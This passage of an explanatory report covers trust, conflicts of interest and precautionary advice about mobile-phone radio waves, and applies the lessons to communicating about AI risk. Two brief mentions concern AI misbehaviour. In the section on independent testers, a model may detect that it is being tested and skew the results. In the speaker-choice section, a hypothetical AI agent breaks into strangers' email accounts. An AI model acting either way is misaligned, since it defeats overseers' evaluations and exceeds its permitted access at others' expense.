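A survey can't show which attitude came first, however. People may fear masts because they distrust the regulator, or they may distrust the regulator because it defends masts. *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003) found that people's existing attitudes to the foods shaped how far they trusted the source of information, which fits the second explanation better. *Predictors of Risk Perception Among General Practitioners and Paediatricians* found that German doctors in these two groups saw lower risks from electromagnetic fields if they trusted the WHO, and higher risks if they trusted citizens' campaigns against masts. Either explanation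 would produce that pattern. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group, and that most of the research provides little evidence about cause. Changing the speaker may therefore achieve less than a survey suggests.

Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, asked British people whom they trusted for information about mobile phone risks. Scientists, doctors, friends and family scored well, while business and national government scored badly. Respondents thought they knew more about the subject than their friends did, so Eiser and White suspect that people were answering whether they trusted their friends in general. In this and similar research, people tend to trust those who seem knowledgeable, concerned for public safety, and open. Companies usually lose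 the most trust on concern and openness.

### How easily people lose trust

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that people lose trust much more easily than they gain it. He and his colleagues had given participants 45 pieces of good or bad news about a nuclear power plant and asked how each would change their trust in its managers. According to a re-analysis by Eiser and White, the bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points on a scale from −7 to +7, and the good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic's explanation is that bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas it is unclear how many good events a day of safe operation contains.

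Later experiments support the asymmetry only under some conditions. Many people already dislike nuclear power, so bad news about it confirms what they think. When White and Eiser attributed the same 12 events to either a nuclear company or a drug company, bad news had a larger effect than good news for the nuclear company, but a smaller one for the drug company. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) also found that people who already distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after hearing news about it, whether the news was good or bad.

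The kind of news also affects trust. White and Eiser compared news of single events with news of standing policies, again for nuclear managers. The table shows how much each raised trust when the news was good and lowered it when the news was bad.

| Average change in trust, out of 3 | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Standing policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

A good policy raised trust about twice as much as a good event did, and as much as a bad policy lowered it. This suggests that a phone company would gain more trust by adopting a rule to publish every mast measurement than by publishing one reassuring measurement.

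In another experiment, plant managers judged correctly or wrongly whether there was a danger, and then either told the public or kept quiet. Trust fell furthest when managers missed a real danger and concealed it. It fell much less when they admitted the mistake, even though they had ignored corrosion in a tank that then leaked toxic material. Trust rose more when managers shut the plant, warned residents, and then admitted that the warning system was faulty than when they warned of a real danger.

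If an official openly admits a single false alarm, people may not trust the official any less or stop listening. Eiser and White expect several false alarms in a row to reduce trust, but they had not tested that. Their participants were also only imagining events at a plant, and residents who had really left their homes overnight might have been less forgiving. In a related experiment, when one doctor wrongly judged a situation safe, people trusted doctors in general a little less. If the same is true of AI companies, one company's concealed incident could harm the credibility of its more open competitors.

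How officials behave can also change how dangerous a hazard seems. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about public meetings. Readers rated the risk higher when the meeting was full of distrust and controversy, even though the risk information was the same. Officials who want people to judge a small risk accurately therefore have a practical reason to treat questioners well.

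### Why people doubted the radio-wave experts

Critics have long said that funding influences research on phones. Huss, Egger and colleagues (2006), in *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects*, tested this with 59 laboratory experiments that exposed volunteers to phone signals and measured outcomes such as brain activity, memory and hormones. Only 4 of the 12 studies funded entirely by industry reported at least one statistically significant effect, compared with 9 of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities. The odds of reporting an effect were therefore about one-ninth as high for the industry-funded studies (odds ratio 0.11), though the confidence interval is wide, from 0.02 to 0.78.

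The industry-funded studies reported more outcomes, typically 17 or 18 against 10, so they had more chances of a false positive. If phones had no effect and each outcome had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, about 60% of studies with 17 or 18 outcomes would report at least one effect, as would about 40% of studies with 10. The industry's 33% is below what chance would produce, and the 82% for public funding is far above it. This check is rough, because measurements on the same volunteers are related and the groups are small, but it suggests that the publicly funded studies may not be a neutral standard either. They could have found real effects, or the researchers could have had their own reasons to emphasise positive results.

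Huss and colleagues say they cannot tell which kind of funding gives the most accurate answer. Studies with both industry and independent funding had the best methods, and 10 of the 14 reported effects. An effect could be a small change in brain waves, which is not necessarily harmful.

van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues (2010), in *Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health*, added 75 newer studies. The industry-funded ones again reported effects least often, but there were only nine of them, and the odds ratio of 0.33 could easily have arisen by chance. Across both periods, the studies most likely to report effects were those that did not name their funder. In the earlier period these had also had the weakest methods. A reader who looks only for industry money would therefore miss the group whose results most needed checking.

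Two of the newer studies used industry money, with a university as an intermediary between the researchers and the sponsor, and both reported effects. Two studies prove little, but they show that an industry can pay for research without controlling its results.

Critics also object that the same people sit on several of the bodies that judge the evidence. ICNIRP both reviews the science and recommends the limits, and Kheifets and colleagues note that the task group for the WHO's 2005 assessment of power-frequency fields approved the policy chapter as well as the scientific ones. Karipidis, who led the WHO's review of cancer in people, is ICNIRP's vice chair. A reviewer in that position helps decide whether his own organisation's limits have missed a danger. ICNIRP replies that its members are independent, that it admits nobody employed by industry, and that it publishes their declared interests.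 This answers the charge of corruption better than the charge that long-time colleagues tend to think alike. But people who serve on several bodies do not always reach reassuring conclusions. Andrew Wood, one of ICNIRP's scientific experts, belonged to Mevissen's team, which concluded that radio waves cause cancer in rats.

Mevissen says the team came under pressure. According to Microwave News' *They Kept Telling Us What To Do* (2026), she told a Swiss news service that an expert acting for the WHO had wanted to decide which studies were eligible and take over the statistical pooling. She later identified him as Jos Verbeek, who coordinated the reviews and helped edit the journal issue that published them. Verbeek replied that WHO meetings on the reviews were confidential and gave only his own opinion, that any review with at least two sufficiently similar studies should preferably pool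 them. He and his fellow editors, including the head of the WHO's radiation unit, wrote that Mevissen's team had departed from its own plan.

The journal's published record doesn't show whether anyone interfered with the review. The review appeared with its alarming conclusion intact, and editors commonly press scientists to follow their plans. Microwave News is openly hostile to ICNIRP and the WHO project, but it reports that the WHO never disclosed how it chose the review teams, so outsiders can't tell whether the editing was ordinary or an attempt to interfere. This secrecy hurts the WHO even if its experts did nothing wrong.

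### What institutions tried

The WHO had given better advice itself. WHO's *Establishing a Dialogue on Risks from Electromagnetic Fields* (2002) is a handbook for officials and companies that want to build power lines or masts. It divides the work into four questions:

- *When to communicate.* Start before the issue becomes controversial, because it is easier to help people form opinions than to change them.
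- *With whom.* Identify everyone with a stake, including the opponents, and find out what they specifically want.
- *What to say.* Present all the evidence, including results that conflict, and admit what is uncertain.
- *How.* Plan the programme, carry it out and evaluate it, for example by asking participants what would improve it.

Where people already distrust officials, the handbook recommends acknowledging the distrust, explaining what is different this time, and asking what would help. It also says "Never hold a closed meeting" and advises against comparing a risk people choose with one they don't. For example, a mother of three who has to live near a mast may take offence if an official compares her exposure with driving at 140 kilometres an hour.

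One weakness of the handbook is that it aims both to protect health and to help companies get timely approval for new facilities. People from an electronics trade association and an electricity research institute also commented on the draft. Suspicious residents could reasonably ask whether a dialogue that follows the handbook can end without a mast being built. The handbook does tell officials to be honest about how much they are willing to change, which is probably the best available answer. Its claim that numbers are of limited use to the general public is less convincing, because people need numbers to tell a rare disease from a common one.

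The mobile industry still uses the handbook. GSMA's *Risk Communication Guide for Mobile Phones and Base Stations* (2023) cites its definition of risk communication as a two-way exchange, and also expresses concern about delays in acquiring antenna sites. Kheifets, who helped to write the handbook, and colleagues judged in 2010 that authorities had moved from ignoring the public to being open to its views, but that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way of involving it. They warned that some consultations only give the impression of an engaged public. Emilie van Deventer, another contributor to the handbook, went on to run the WHO reviews whose meetings are confidential. The rule against closed meetings concerned talks with communities, and scientists may need privacy to argue frankly. Still, the WHO could easily have published an account of who chose the reviewers, and how.

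*Community engagement programs on radiation and health* (Brzozek and Karipidis, 2023) compares two ways Australia's radiation agency has heard from the public. From 2003 to 2022 the agency kept a register where people could report symptoms they blamed on electromagnetic fields. It received 180 reports, of which 71 mentioned smart electricity meters and only three mentioned 5G. People who reported symptoms got a confirmation but no advice. In 2016 the agency opened "Talk to a Scientist", which lets people email its scientists or phone them during a 90-minute session on two days a week. By August 2022 the agency had answered 6,546 enquiries through this program, about 65% of them on electromagnetic fields. In 2020 alone, 441 were about 5G.

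That is roughly 1,000 enquiries a year, compared with about ten reports a year to the register. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the register accepted only health complaints and the line takes any question about radiation. But some complainants told the agency that the register failed to engage with them, so people probably prefer a service that replies.

Brzozek and Karipidis go further and call the line successful in addressing people's concerns. Both worked for the agency, which had never formally evaluated whether callers were satisfied. The number of calls shows that people wanted an answer, but not that they believed it. Enquiries about 5G fell after 2020, perhaps because people got used to the technology, the news moved on, or some callers gave up on the agency. A short follow-up survey could have distinguished between these explanations.

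### Whom people believe about AI

AI companies are in much the same position as the phone companies. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Over half of the AI experts Pew surveyed gave the same answers. By contrast, 76% of Americans told Pew in late 2024 that they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. That question covered scientists in general, however, and people may feel differently about a scientist who works for an AI company.

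Trust in regulators varies greatly between countries. In another Pew survey, published in October 2025, 89% of Indians but only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. A government spokesperson who suits one country may therefore be a poor choice in another. Germans and Greeks also differ in their concern about radio waves, according to *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*.

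Asking people about their confidence in a company "to develop AI responsibly" combines questions about its ability and its motives. Someone who thinks the company is brilliant but greedy could give the same answer as someone who thinks it is well-meaning but careless. A communicator who wants to know what to change should ask separately whether people think the company can control its systems and whether they think it would tell the public if it could not.

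### Are AI companies' warnings marketing?

Unlike phone companies, some AI companies warn that their technology could be catastrophic, and critics think they profit from these warnings. A warning can make a product sound powerful, and it can encourage rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among its most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that the California safety law the company had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

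The reply weakens the charge about small competitors, but it doesn't answer the simpler suspicion that alarming statements attract investors and customers. A company that says its model is safe raises the opposite suspicion, that it is playing down the risks to sell the model. Companies answer that they publish their test results and let outsiders test some models before release.

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, but it may still be true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. A scientist with nothing to gain would warn the public 60% of the time if the danger were real and 10% if it were not. After such a warning, the listener should put the danger at 60%, because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and 0.12 is 60% of the total. A company that likes to sound powerful might warn 90% of the time if the danger were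 real and 60% if it were not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to about 27%. If a company would call its system safe 95% of the time when it was safe and 80% when it was not, its reassurance should lower the estimate only from 20% to about 17%.

These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate a common mistake. People who dismiss a company's warning as an advertisement often treat the warning as a reason to worry less than before. That would make sense only if companies warned more often about safe systems than about dangerous ones.

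Warnings from people outside the companies deserve more weight, and so do statements that disadvantage the speaker. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. A company's detailed report of its own system's misbehaviour, which outsiders can check, is also better evidence than a general statement that AI could be catastrophic.

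### What independent testers can supply

Outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute can check what a model can do without relying on the company's account, and they don't sell the model. That gives people a reason to trust them that no company can offer. But testers usually need the developer's cooperation to examine a model before its release, so the company influences what they see and for how long. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI agents, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although the companies have given it free access to models. The phone studies that industry funded through a university suggest that such arrangements can work if testers are free to publish unwelcome results.

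Testers also can't settle forecasts such as Christiano's, and their results may be misleading if a model detects that it is being tested. A government's institute may share the government's reputation, so in a country where few people trust officials, a university or consumer group might be a better choice to present the same finding.

### Choosing a speaker

Choosing a speaker is easiest one question at a time, because nobody is the best source for every part of a message about, for example, an AI agent that has broken into strangers' email accounts.

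| What people ask | Who should answer | What the speaker should admit |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The company, which has the records | It has a financial interest in how the incident looks |
| Does the fix work? | An outside tester with access to the system | What the tester could not examine |
| Could later systems do something worse? | Two scientists who disagree | This is a forecast, and any ties they have to developers |
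| What will the authorities do? | The official responsible | What the authorities have not decided |

The communicator can then give two random groups of readers the same text, attributed to a different speaker in each group, and ask whether they believe it, what they think it means, and why. Assigning readers at random avoids the problem that made the surveys hard to interpret. If both groups disbelieve the text, the communicator probably needs to look at the message or the institution's past conduct before looking for a different speaker.

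Institutions should choose speakers for competence first, and use audience trust to decide between competent candidates. The people an audience trusts most may not know the evidence. Some German doctors trust campaigners against masts, for example, and many people trust their friends. A popular local doctor who has not read the studies should not present them, but could chair the meeting and make sure that residents get answers. Institutions should also avoid hiring a trusted person to deliver the institution's conclusions, because people who discover the arrangement will have good reason to distrust both the speaker and the institution.

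### What disclosure does

Speakers who disclose an interest usually lose some credibility. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, randomly varying the quality of the methods and the source of the funding. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial as when the government had, and this gap was just as large for rigorous trials as for poor ones. So disclosure made them more cautious but did not help them tell a good industry study from a bad one.

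Disclosing a conflict of interest can also change how the person disclosing it behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When these advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not correct enough for it. Those guessers ended up further from the truth than guessers who knew nothing about the conflict. Perhaps the advisers felt that having warned the guessers entitled them to exaggerate more.

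Neither experiment justifies hiding an interest, which would also be unfair to the audience. The experiments by Eiser and White suggest that people punish concealment more severely than mistakes, and phone researchers who did not name their funders gave readers no way to judge them. But disclosing a conflict of interest does not resolve it. Where possible, an institution should remove the conflict, for instance by letting somebody else choose the researchers and publish the results. Where it can't, it should disclose what the interest is and what limits its influence. "This study was funded by industry" gives readers a reason to be suspicious but does not help them judge how suspicious to be. A more useful disclosure would be "A phone company paid for this study, a university chose the researchers, and the company did not see the results before publication."

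## Giving precautionary advice when harm is unproven

After grading the evidence, learning what people fear and finding a speaker they trust, a communicator still has to decide what to advise. Precautionary advice asks people to reduce an exposure that nobody has shown to be harmful. People who follow it will be better off if the harm turns out to be real, but otherwise it may have inconvenienced and worried them for nothing. Britain had to decide whether to give such advice about mobile phones at the end of the 1990s, and psychologists have since run experiments on how precautionary advice affects readers.

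### The Stewart report

In 1999 Britain's public health minister asked for an independent inquiry into mobile phones. The Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, chaired by the biologist Sir William Stewart, held public meetings in five cities. Its report, *Mobile Phones and Health* (2000), is usually called the Stewart report.

The group concluded that, on balance, exposure below the official limits did not harm the general population. But some experiments had found biological effects below the limits, there was little research on phones in particular, and some people might be more sensitive than others. The group therefore decided it could not call the exposure totally free of potential harm, and recommended precaution until better evidence arrived. It acknowledged that precaution has costs and asked for another review within three years.

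Some recommendations in Britain's 2000 Stewart report on mobile phones were measures that only authorities or companies could carry out. The report recommended that the government adopt ICNIRP's limits for the public in place of Britain's own, that every new mast go through the normal planning process, and that the strongest part of a mast's beam not fall on school grounds unless the school and parents agreed. Other recommendations were personal advice. The report advised discouraging children from making non-essential calls. It said adults who wished to reduce their exposure could use hands-free kits "of proven effectiveness", a careful qualification because some tests had cast doubt on the kits.

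The report's strongest evidence of harm concerned driving. Using a phone at the wheel substantially raised the risk of an accident, and hands-free calls seemed about as dangerous as hand-held ones. A hands-free kit can therefore reduce exposure to radio waves without making it safe to call while driving. The group wanted the government to send every household a leaflet covering both subjects, and careless wording could easily have led drivers to think the kit solved both problems.

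The group's caution owed much to BSE, or mad cow disease. British ministers had assured people for years that beef was safe, but in 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably spread to humans. Stewart had been the government's chief scientific adviser from 1990 to 1995, though nobody blamed him personally. In 2001 he told a parliamentary committee, "Never again will any scientific committee say that there is no risk". Stilgoe (2007), in *The (co-)production of public uncertainty*, quotes the remark as a sign of how the scandal had changed official advice.

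A committee can reasonably refuse to call anything safe, but then people learn nothing from its refusal to call phones safe unless it also says how large a harm it has ruled out.

### Did the report spread fear?

Advice to be careful about something that probably did no harm confused some of the press. According to Prospect's *Safety quacks*, the *Mirror* called the report "shambolic" and the *Evening Standard* wrote of "safety chaos".

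In *Dial-a-scare*, the sociologist Burgess (2005) describes the Stewart report on mobile phones as two reports in one. He considers the scientific review exemplary, but says the expert group then added precautions to acknowledge public anxiety. He doubts that the public was very anxious, because people were buying phones eagerly. In his view, officials were responding to newspapers and a few campaigners, and wanted to show that they had learned from BSE. Burgess argues that a gap in knowledge justifies research, but that telling people to change their behaviour requires some sign of an actual hazard.

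Burgess's best example is the advice about children. In January 2005 Stewart went further and said that children under eight should not have mobile phones, although no new research had shown that phones harmed children. Burgess calls the age limit arbitrary. He also argues that children's thinner skulls might not matter, because effects that don't involve heating may not grow with signal strength. This answers only part of the case for caution, since Stewart's group had also pointed out that children's nervous systems are still developing and that they would use phones for more years than adults. Later research found no increase in brain tumours among young users, but nobody could have known that in 2000.

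Burgess also suspects that the advice made parents more anxious, though he says this is speculation. He has better evidence about the press. *Cellular Phones, Public Fears, and a Culture of Precaution* reports that the *Guardian* advised children to hold their phones at a distance after American research suggested that children might be especially vulnerable. It also says that no British news outlet covered an official Dutch report that found no evidence of a hazard and no need to limit children's use. So an official who announces a precaution should expect newspapers to repeat it and omit the reassuring evidence.

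Stilgoe sees the report more favourably. He conducted 31 interviews, mostly with scientists, and traces the trouble to the National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the government on radiation. When people asked whether phones were safe, the board replied that phones complied with the guidelines. But people had read about new experiments and were asking whether the guidelines themselves were good enough. Stewart's group took that question seriously, admitted what scientists did not know, and called for research on matters that worried the public. A research programme later funded studies of people who blamed their symptoms on electromagnetic fields.

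Stilgoe saw this as progress, but he also found inconsistencies. When scientists objected that the advice went beyond the evidence, its defenders pointed to public concern. When members of parliament asked whether churches and hospitals should also count as sensitive sites for masts, Stewart replied that he didn't much care what the building was as long as the mast met the guidelines. Local authorities were left unsure whether they could consider health when deciding whether to approve a mast.

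The interviews also suggest that the group chose precaution from the start, and that this changed how it judged the science. One member said public perception came up at almost every meeting, though another recalled the uncertainty becoming apparent only as they analysed the results. If Stilgoe is right, the group worked in the wrong order, because advisers who decide on precaution first will tend to find enough uncertainty to justify it.

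In *Anticipating or accommodating to public concern?*, Wardman and Lofstedt likewise conclude that the British approach developed partly in response to conflict over what the public wanted, not only from the foresight that officials claimed.

Neither Burgess nor Stilgoe measured how the report affected public opinion. Burgess inferred it from newspapers, and Stilgoe mostly interviewed experts. Phone sales kept rising, but people can buy a phone and still worry about it. To learn how precautionary advice affects people, researchers have to give it to some and withhold it from others.

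### Is public concern a reason for precaution?

While Britain was carrying out the Stewart report's recommendations, WHO staff went further in a 2003 draft policy. They wrote that fear can itself be a harm, and listed precautions governments might take "to reduce exposure or concern". On this view, officials could have a reason to restrict masts even if they thought masts were safe.

The mobile network operator Vodafone commissioned the American consultant Peter Sandman to respond. In *Because People Are Concerned*, Sandman explains that the company could decline to publish his essay but could not change it. He discloses that he had worked for other phone companies and, on infectious diseases, for the WHO.

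Sandman distinguishes the technical size of a risk from "outrage", his word for the fear and anger people feel when, for example, somebody imposes a risk on them or ignores their questions. He agrees officials must respond to outrage, but thinks they should address its causes by apologising, admitting mistakes and sharing control. Tightening the rules on a risk officials believe is small uses money and attention that could go to a worse one. It may also convince people the danger is real. He would make an exception for measures that are cheap, easy and remove the risk completely, as when a parent turns on a light for a child who is afraid of the dark.

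He supports this by noting that campaigners' influence depends on public concern, so they would have reason to hesitate before demanding strict precautions if these calmed people down. They don't hesitate, which suggests that they don't expect precautions to calm anyone.

Sandman wants governments to tell people what they can do if they are concerned, and let them choose. He expects this to work better than announcing official protections or urging everyone to take precautions. He admits he found little research on the question and relied mainly on theory and thirty years of consulting.

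His argument is strong when officials have good grounds for thinking a risk is small. When they don't know, the uncertainty may justify precaution, and the amount of public concern adds little to the case. Concern can still matter for reasons other than health. If residents object to a mast because nobody consulted them, a council can reasonably move it, but it should say that it did so because residents wanted it moved. If it cites health instead, it gives people who live near other masts an exaggerated idea of the risk.

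### What the first experiments found

In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested whether precautions reassure people, using 246 students and employees at the University of Innsbruck. Everyone read that ICNIRP considered the current limits adequate. Some read nothing about precautions, while others also read one of three additions: that ICNIRP nevertheless recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, that many communities wanted masts kept away from schools and hospitals, or that Switzerland had made its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend a lot of time. Participants then rated how threatened they felt by "electrosmog", a popular word for man-made fields, from 1 to 7.

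People who read about any of the three precautions felt more threatened on average than those who read about none, although the result for keeping exposure low fell just short of statistical significance. The groups had not differed in their ratings of six other risks, such as smoking and nuclear power, before reading, so it is less likely that one group contained more anxious people.

Half the participants also read that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether current protection was sufficient. This made no measurable difference. Perhaps people pay more attention to authorities' actions than to scientists' doubts, or perhaps one sentence was too little to affect anyone.

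In a second experiment, with 84 people, the added sentence said that many local authorities wanted residents involved in deciding where masts went. Readers of this sentence had less trust that public health was protected, but they did not feel significantly more or less threatened. This evidence is weaker because the researchers measured three outcomes, which raises the chance of a false positive to as much as 14%. The experiment also tested only a sentence about participation, and residents who actually help to choose a site might react quite differently.

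Later work found smaller effects. In *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) ran a larger experiment in nine countries, varying the precautions described, how the text framed them, and whether people rated phones or masts first. They found "only partial support" for the prediction that information about precautions raises perceived risk. But they found no evidence that it lowers concern, which was the hope behind the WHO's draft.

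*The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (Böhmert, 2018), which combined the existing studies, found that advice on reducing exposure raised the perceived risk of phones and masts. A review published in 2020 found that these effects were small, with no significant effect on the perceived risk of radio waves in general and inconsistent results on trust.

Böhmert also studied which people react to precautionary advice. In *The Effects of Precautionary Messages about Electromagnetic Fields from Mobile Phones* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2017), 298 students read a text with or without precautionary information. The effect of this information on how threatened they felt depended on how anxious they generally were, and this relationship differed between men and women. Böhmert concludes in his thesis that the advice mainly affects people who are not usually anxious, although the pattern was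 less clear when he asked about danger with and without precautions. Perhaps anxious people have already considered the danger, so they learn little from the advice.

The students who read the precautionary text were no more anxious at that moment than the others. Another of Böhmert's experiments found no increase in symptoms after such a text. He concludes that the rise in perceived risk is too small to have further effects. If so, precautionary advice does some harm, but not much, and Burgess's account of worried parents probably exaggerates it. But Böhmert's participants read one text once, whereas British parents read about Stewart's warnings for years.

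Attempts to make the advice less alarming failed. Explaining that it was meant for concerned people had no effect, and explaining why the precautions work made people think it was more dangerous to go without them.

### The same advice in Germany and Greece

The most recent experiments tested the kind of advice that radiation agencies now publish. For *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (2025), Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues surveyed 727 adults in Germany and 721 in Greece. All read that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits but that some uncertainties remained. About half also read six tips, such as keeping calls short and not calling when reception is poor.

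The tips did not significantly change worry or trust in either country. Germans who read them rated phones as more dangerous "if you do not take any precautions", 3.56 against 3.21 out of 7. The researchers report no effect in Greece, but the rating was also higher there among people who read the tips, 4.64 against 4.40. The difference between the two increases is small enough that it could be due to chance.

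Half of the people who read the tips saw them worded as recommendations, and the other half saw them worded as information. The wording made no significant difference. Sandman had expected people to react better when officials offer precautions than when they urge them, but these two versions may have been too alike to test his idea properly.

The same team's larger study, *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, appeared in January 2026, though the team collected the data for both studies in spring 2024. It randomly assigned 2,169 people, 1,040 in Germany and 1,129 in Greece, to read one of three texts. One gave basic information, and another added simple tips. The longest also explained the difference between prevention, which deals with a known risk such as smoking, and precaution, which deals with a possible one. The researchers hoped this would help readers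 see why an agency might give tips about something it did not consider harmful.

| Average rating out of 7 | Basic text | With tips | With tips and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about fields from phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if you take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if you take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation protection authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
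| Confidence that you can reduce your exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |
| How consistent the text seemed | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.36 |

The simple tips did not significantly change worry or trust. They raised the perceived danger of taking no precautions by 0.36 points, and this time the increase was significant in both countries. They also made people more confident that they could reduce their exposure. In earlier British interviews, people seemed to find it contradictory when an agency reported no harm and then recommended precautions, but readers here found the text with tips more consistent than the basic text.

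Average worry was 0.13 points higher with the tips, a difference that was not statistically significant. Allowing for chance, the true difference could be anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 0.3 points, so the study rules out a large rise in worry among readers like these but not a small one.

The explanation did not reassure readers. People who read it worried more than people who read the basic text, though not significantly more than those who read only the tips. A small part of the increase arose because slightly more Greeks happened to get the longest text, and the researchers' analysis takes this imbalance into account. The researchers suggest that a longer text makes people think harder about a danger, or that readers take its length as a sign that the matter is serious. The experiment could not separate the effect of length from that of content, because nobody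 read an equally long text about something else.

People's worry depended far more on their country than on which text they read. Average worry was 1.75 points higher in Greece (4.30) than in Germany (2.55), while the most and least worrying texts differed by 0.30. Some of the gap between countries may reflect how people answer surveys, since Greeks also expressed more interest in articles about hospital hygiene and vitamin pills. But Greeks were already more worried and less trusting in earlier surveys. In 2010, 75% of them thought the authorities did not protect them adequately from electromagnetic fields, compared with 58% across the EU.

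Greece also has stricter exposure limits than ICNIRP recommends, while Germany follows ICNIRP. The strict limits haven't calmed the Greek public, though public worry may have led to them. An agency that translates a successful German leaflet into Greek should not expect it to produce the levels of worry or trust found in Germany.

### Personal tips and official limits

Many of the early experiments described what authorities were doing, such as tightening limits, while the newer ones mostly gave people tips for using their own phones. The German and Greek team proposes that this explains why the newer studies found less alarm. Readers can act on tips themselves, but news of a stricter limit implies that authorities see a danger and leaves readers dependent on other people's decisions.

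The idea is plausible, and Sandman's preference for voluntary steps is consistent with it. But the researchers say nobody has compared the two kinds of information in one experiment. The early and later studies also differed in other ways. The Innsbruck participants were mostly young people at one university in 2003 and 2004, and they read largely about masts, which individuals cannot switch off. The later participants were a broad range of adults who read about their own handsets in 2024. Any of these differences could explain the results.

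A direct test would give randomly chosen people the same basic text and add either phone tips, news of a stricter limit, or an equally long passage about something harmless, such as how a phone finds the nearest mast. Everyone would then answer the same questions. Until somebody does this, a communicator can reasonably choose simple tips over a long explanation, but should not promise that the tips won't worry people.

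Official measures may be worth taking even if they alarm people. If masts near schools were dangerous and the government moved them, parents would be right to worry.

### Testing a draft

The German and Greek studies show how an agency can test its advice before publishing it. The researchers first asked 14 Germans and 4 Greeks to think aloud as they worked through the study materials, which can be a cheap way to find confusing sentences. In the main studies, they randomly assigned people to the texts and compared each version with a basic text without tips. Without that comparison, an agency could not tell whether its advice had worried readers or they had been worried already.

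The researchers also published their predictions before collecting the data, so they could not later change them to fit the results. Several predictions were wrong, including that tips would increase worry and reduce trust, and that the explanation would undo these effects. The researchers had not registered a prediction that the longest text would cause more worry than the basic one, so that finding needs confirmation.

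An agency should choose its main outcome in advance for the same reason, since every extra outcome is another chance of a false positive.

A test also needs enough people. The researchers calculated that the larger study needed 969 participants, or 323 for each text, to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect and a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there. A small effect here could mean that the texts with the highest and lowest average scores differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. That is roughly 0.4 points on the worry scale. They recruited over 1,000 people in each country so that they could analyse each country separately.

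As a rule of thumb, comparing two texts takes 16/*d*² readers per text, where *d* is the difference divided by the standard deviation. The 0.13-point difference in worry is about 0.077 standard deviations, so confirming it would take around 2,700 readers per text. The second Innsbruck experiment had about 42 people in each group and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Small experiments miss most real effects of ordinary size, and the effects they do detect tend to look larger than they are.

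The choice of what to measure matters most. The researchers wrote their conclusions for a communicator who wants to give advice without increasing the public's perception of risk. That goal makes sense only if that perception is already about right or too high. A leaflet about smoking that left readers as unconcerned as before would have failed. Agencies should instead aim for accurate judgment, which a 7-point scale of danger cannot measure because it has no correct score. Questions with right and wrong answers are more useful, and might be used to test a leaflet about headsets.

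| Question for readers | Answer the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Have studies shown that phones cause brain cancer? | No |
| Could the heaviest callers still face a small extra risk? | Yes, researchers cannot exclude it |
| What reduces the exposure of your head during a call? | Moving the phone away from it |
| Does a hands-free kit make it safe to call while driving? | No |

If the tips led more readers to believe that studies had shown a danger, the agency should rewrite the leaflet, even if nobody felt more worried. If readers answered correctly and worried a little more, it could publish the leaflet unchanged.

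Laboratory conditions can also make a leaflet seem more effective than it is. The researchers kept each text on the screen for at least 30 seconds and excluded people who failed an attention check, whereas readers of a real leaflet will skim it. They also attributed the texts to an invented agency, so an agency that people distrust should repeat the test under its own name. Neither study measured whether anyone changed their behaviour, which a follow-up a few weeks later would show.

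### Advice about AI

The German and Greek team thinks its findings may help with other new technologies, though they may not transfer completely. Böhmert leaves open whether his results apply to other risks. Experiments on radio waves can therefore give researchers ideas about what to test in advice about AI, but they cannot show how people will react to that advice.

Some fraudsters clone a person's voice and call that person's relatives to ask for money. A family can agree on a code word in advance and ask for it whenever a relative calls with an urgent request. A fraudster who has copied the voice from recordings will not know the word. Like the phone tips, this advice takes little effort to follow and gives people something to do.

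Unlike harm from mobile phones, which is unproven, voice-cloning fraud is a real crime, so advice about it is prevention rather than precaution. The usual wording about phones, that there is no evidence of harm but people may wish to be careful, would understate the risk. The advice should say that criminals do this, that nobody knows how likely a particular family is to be targeted, and that a code word may help. Some readers will worry more, but those who had never heard of cloned voices may have been worrying too little.

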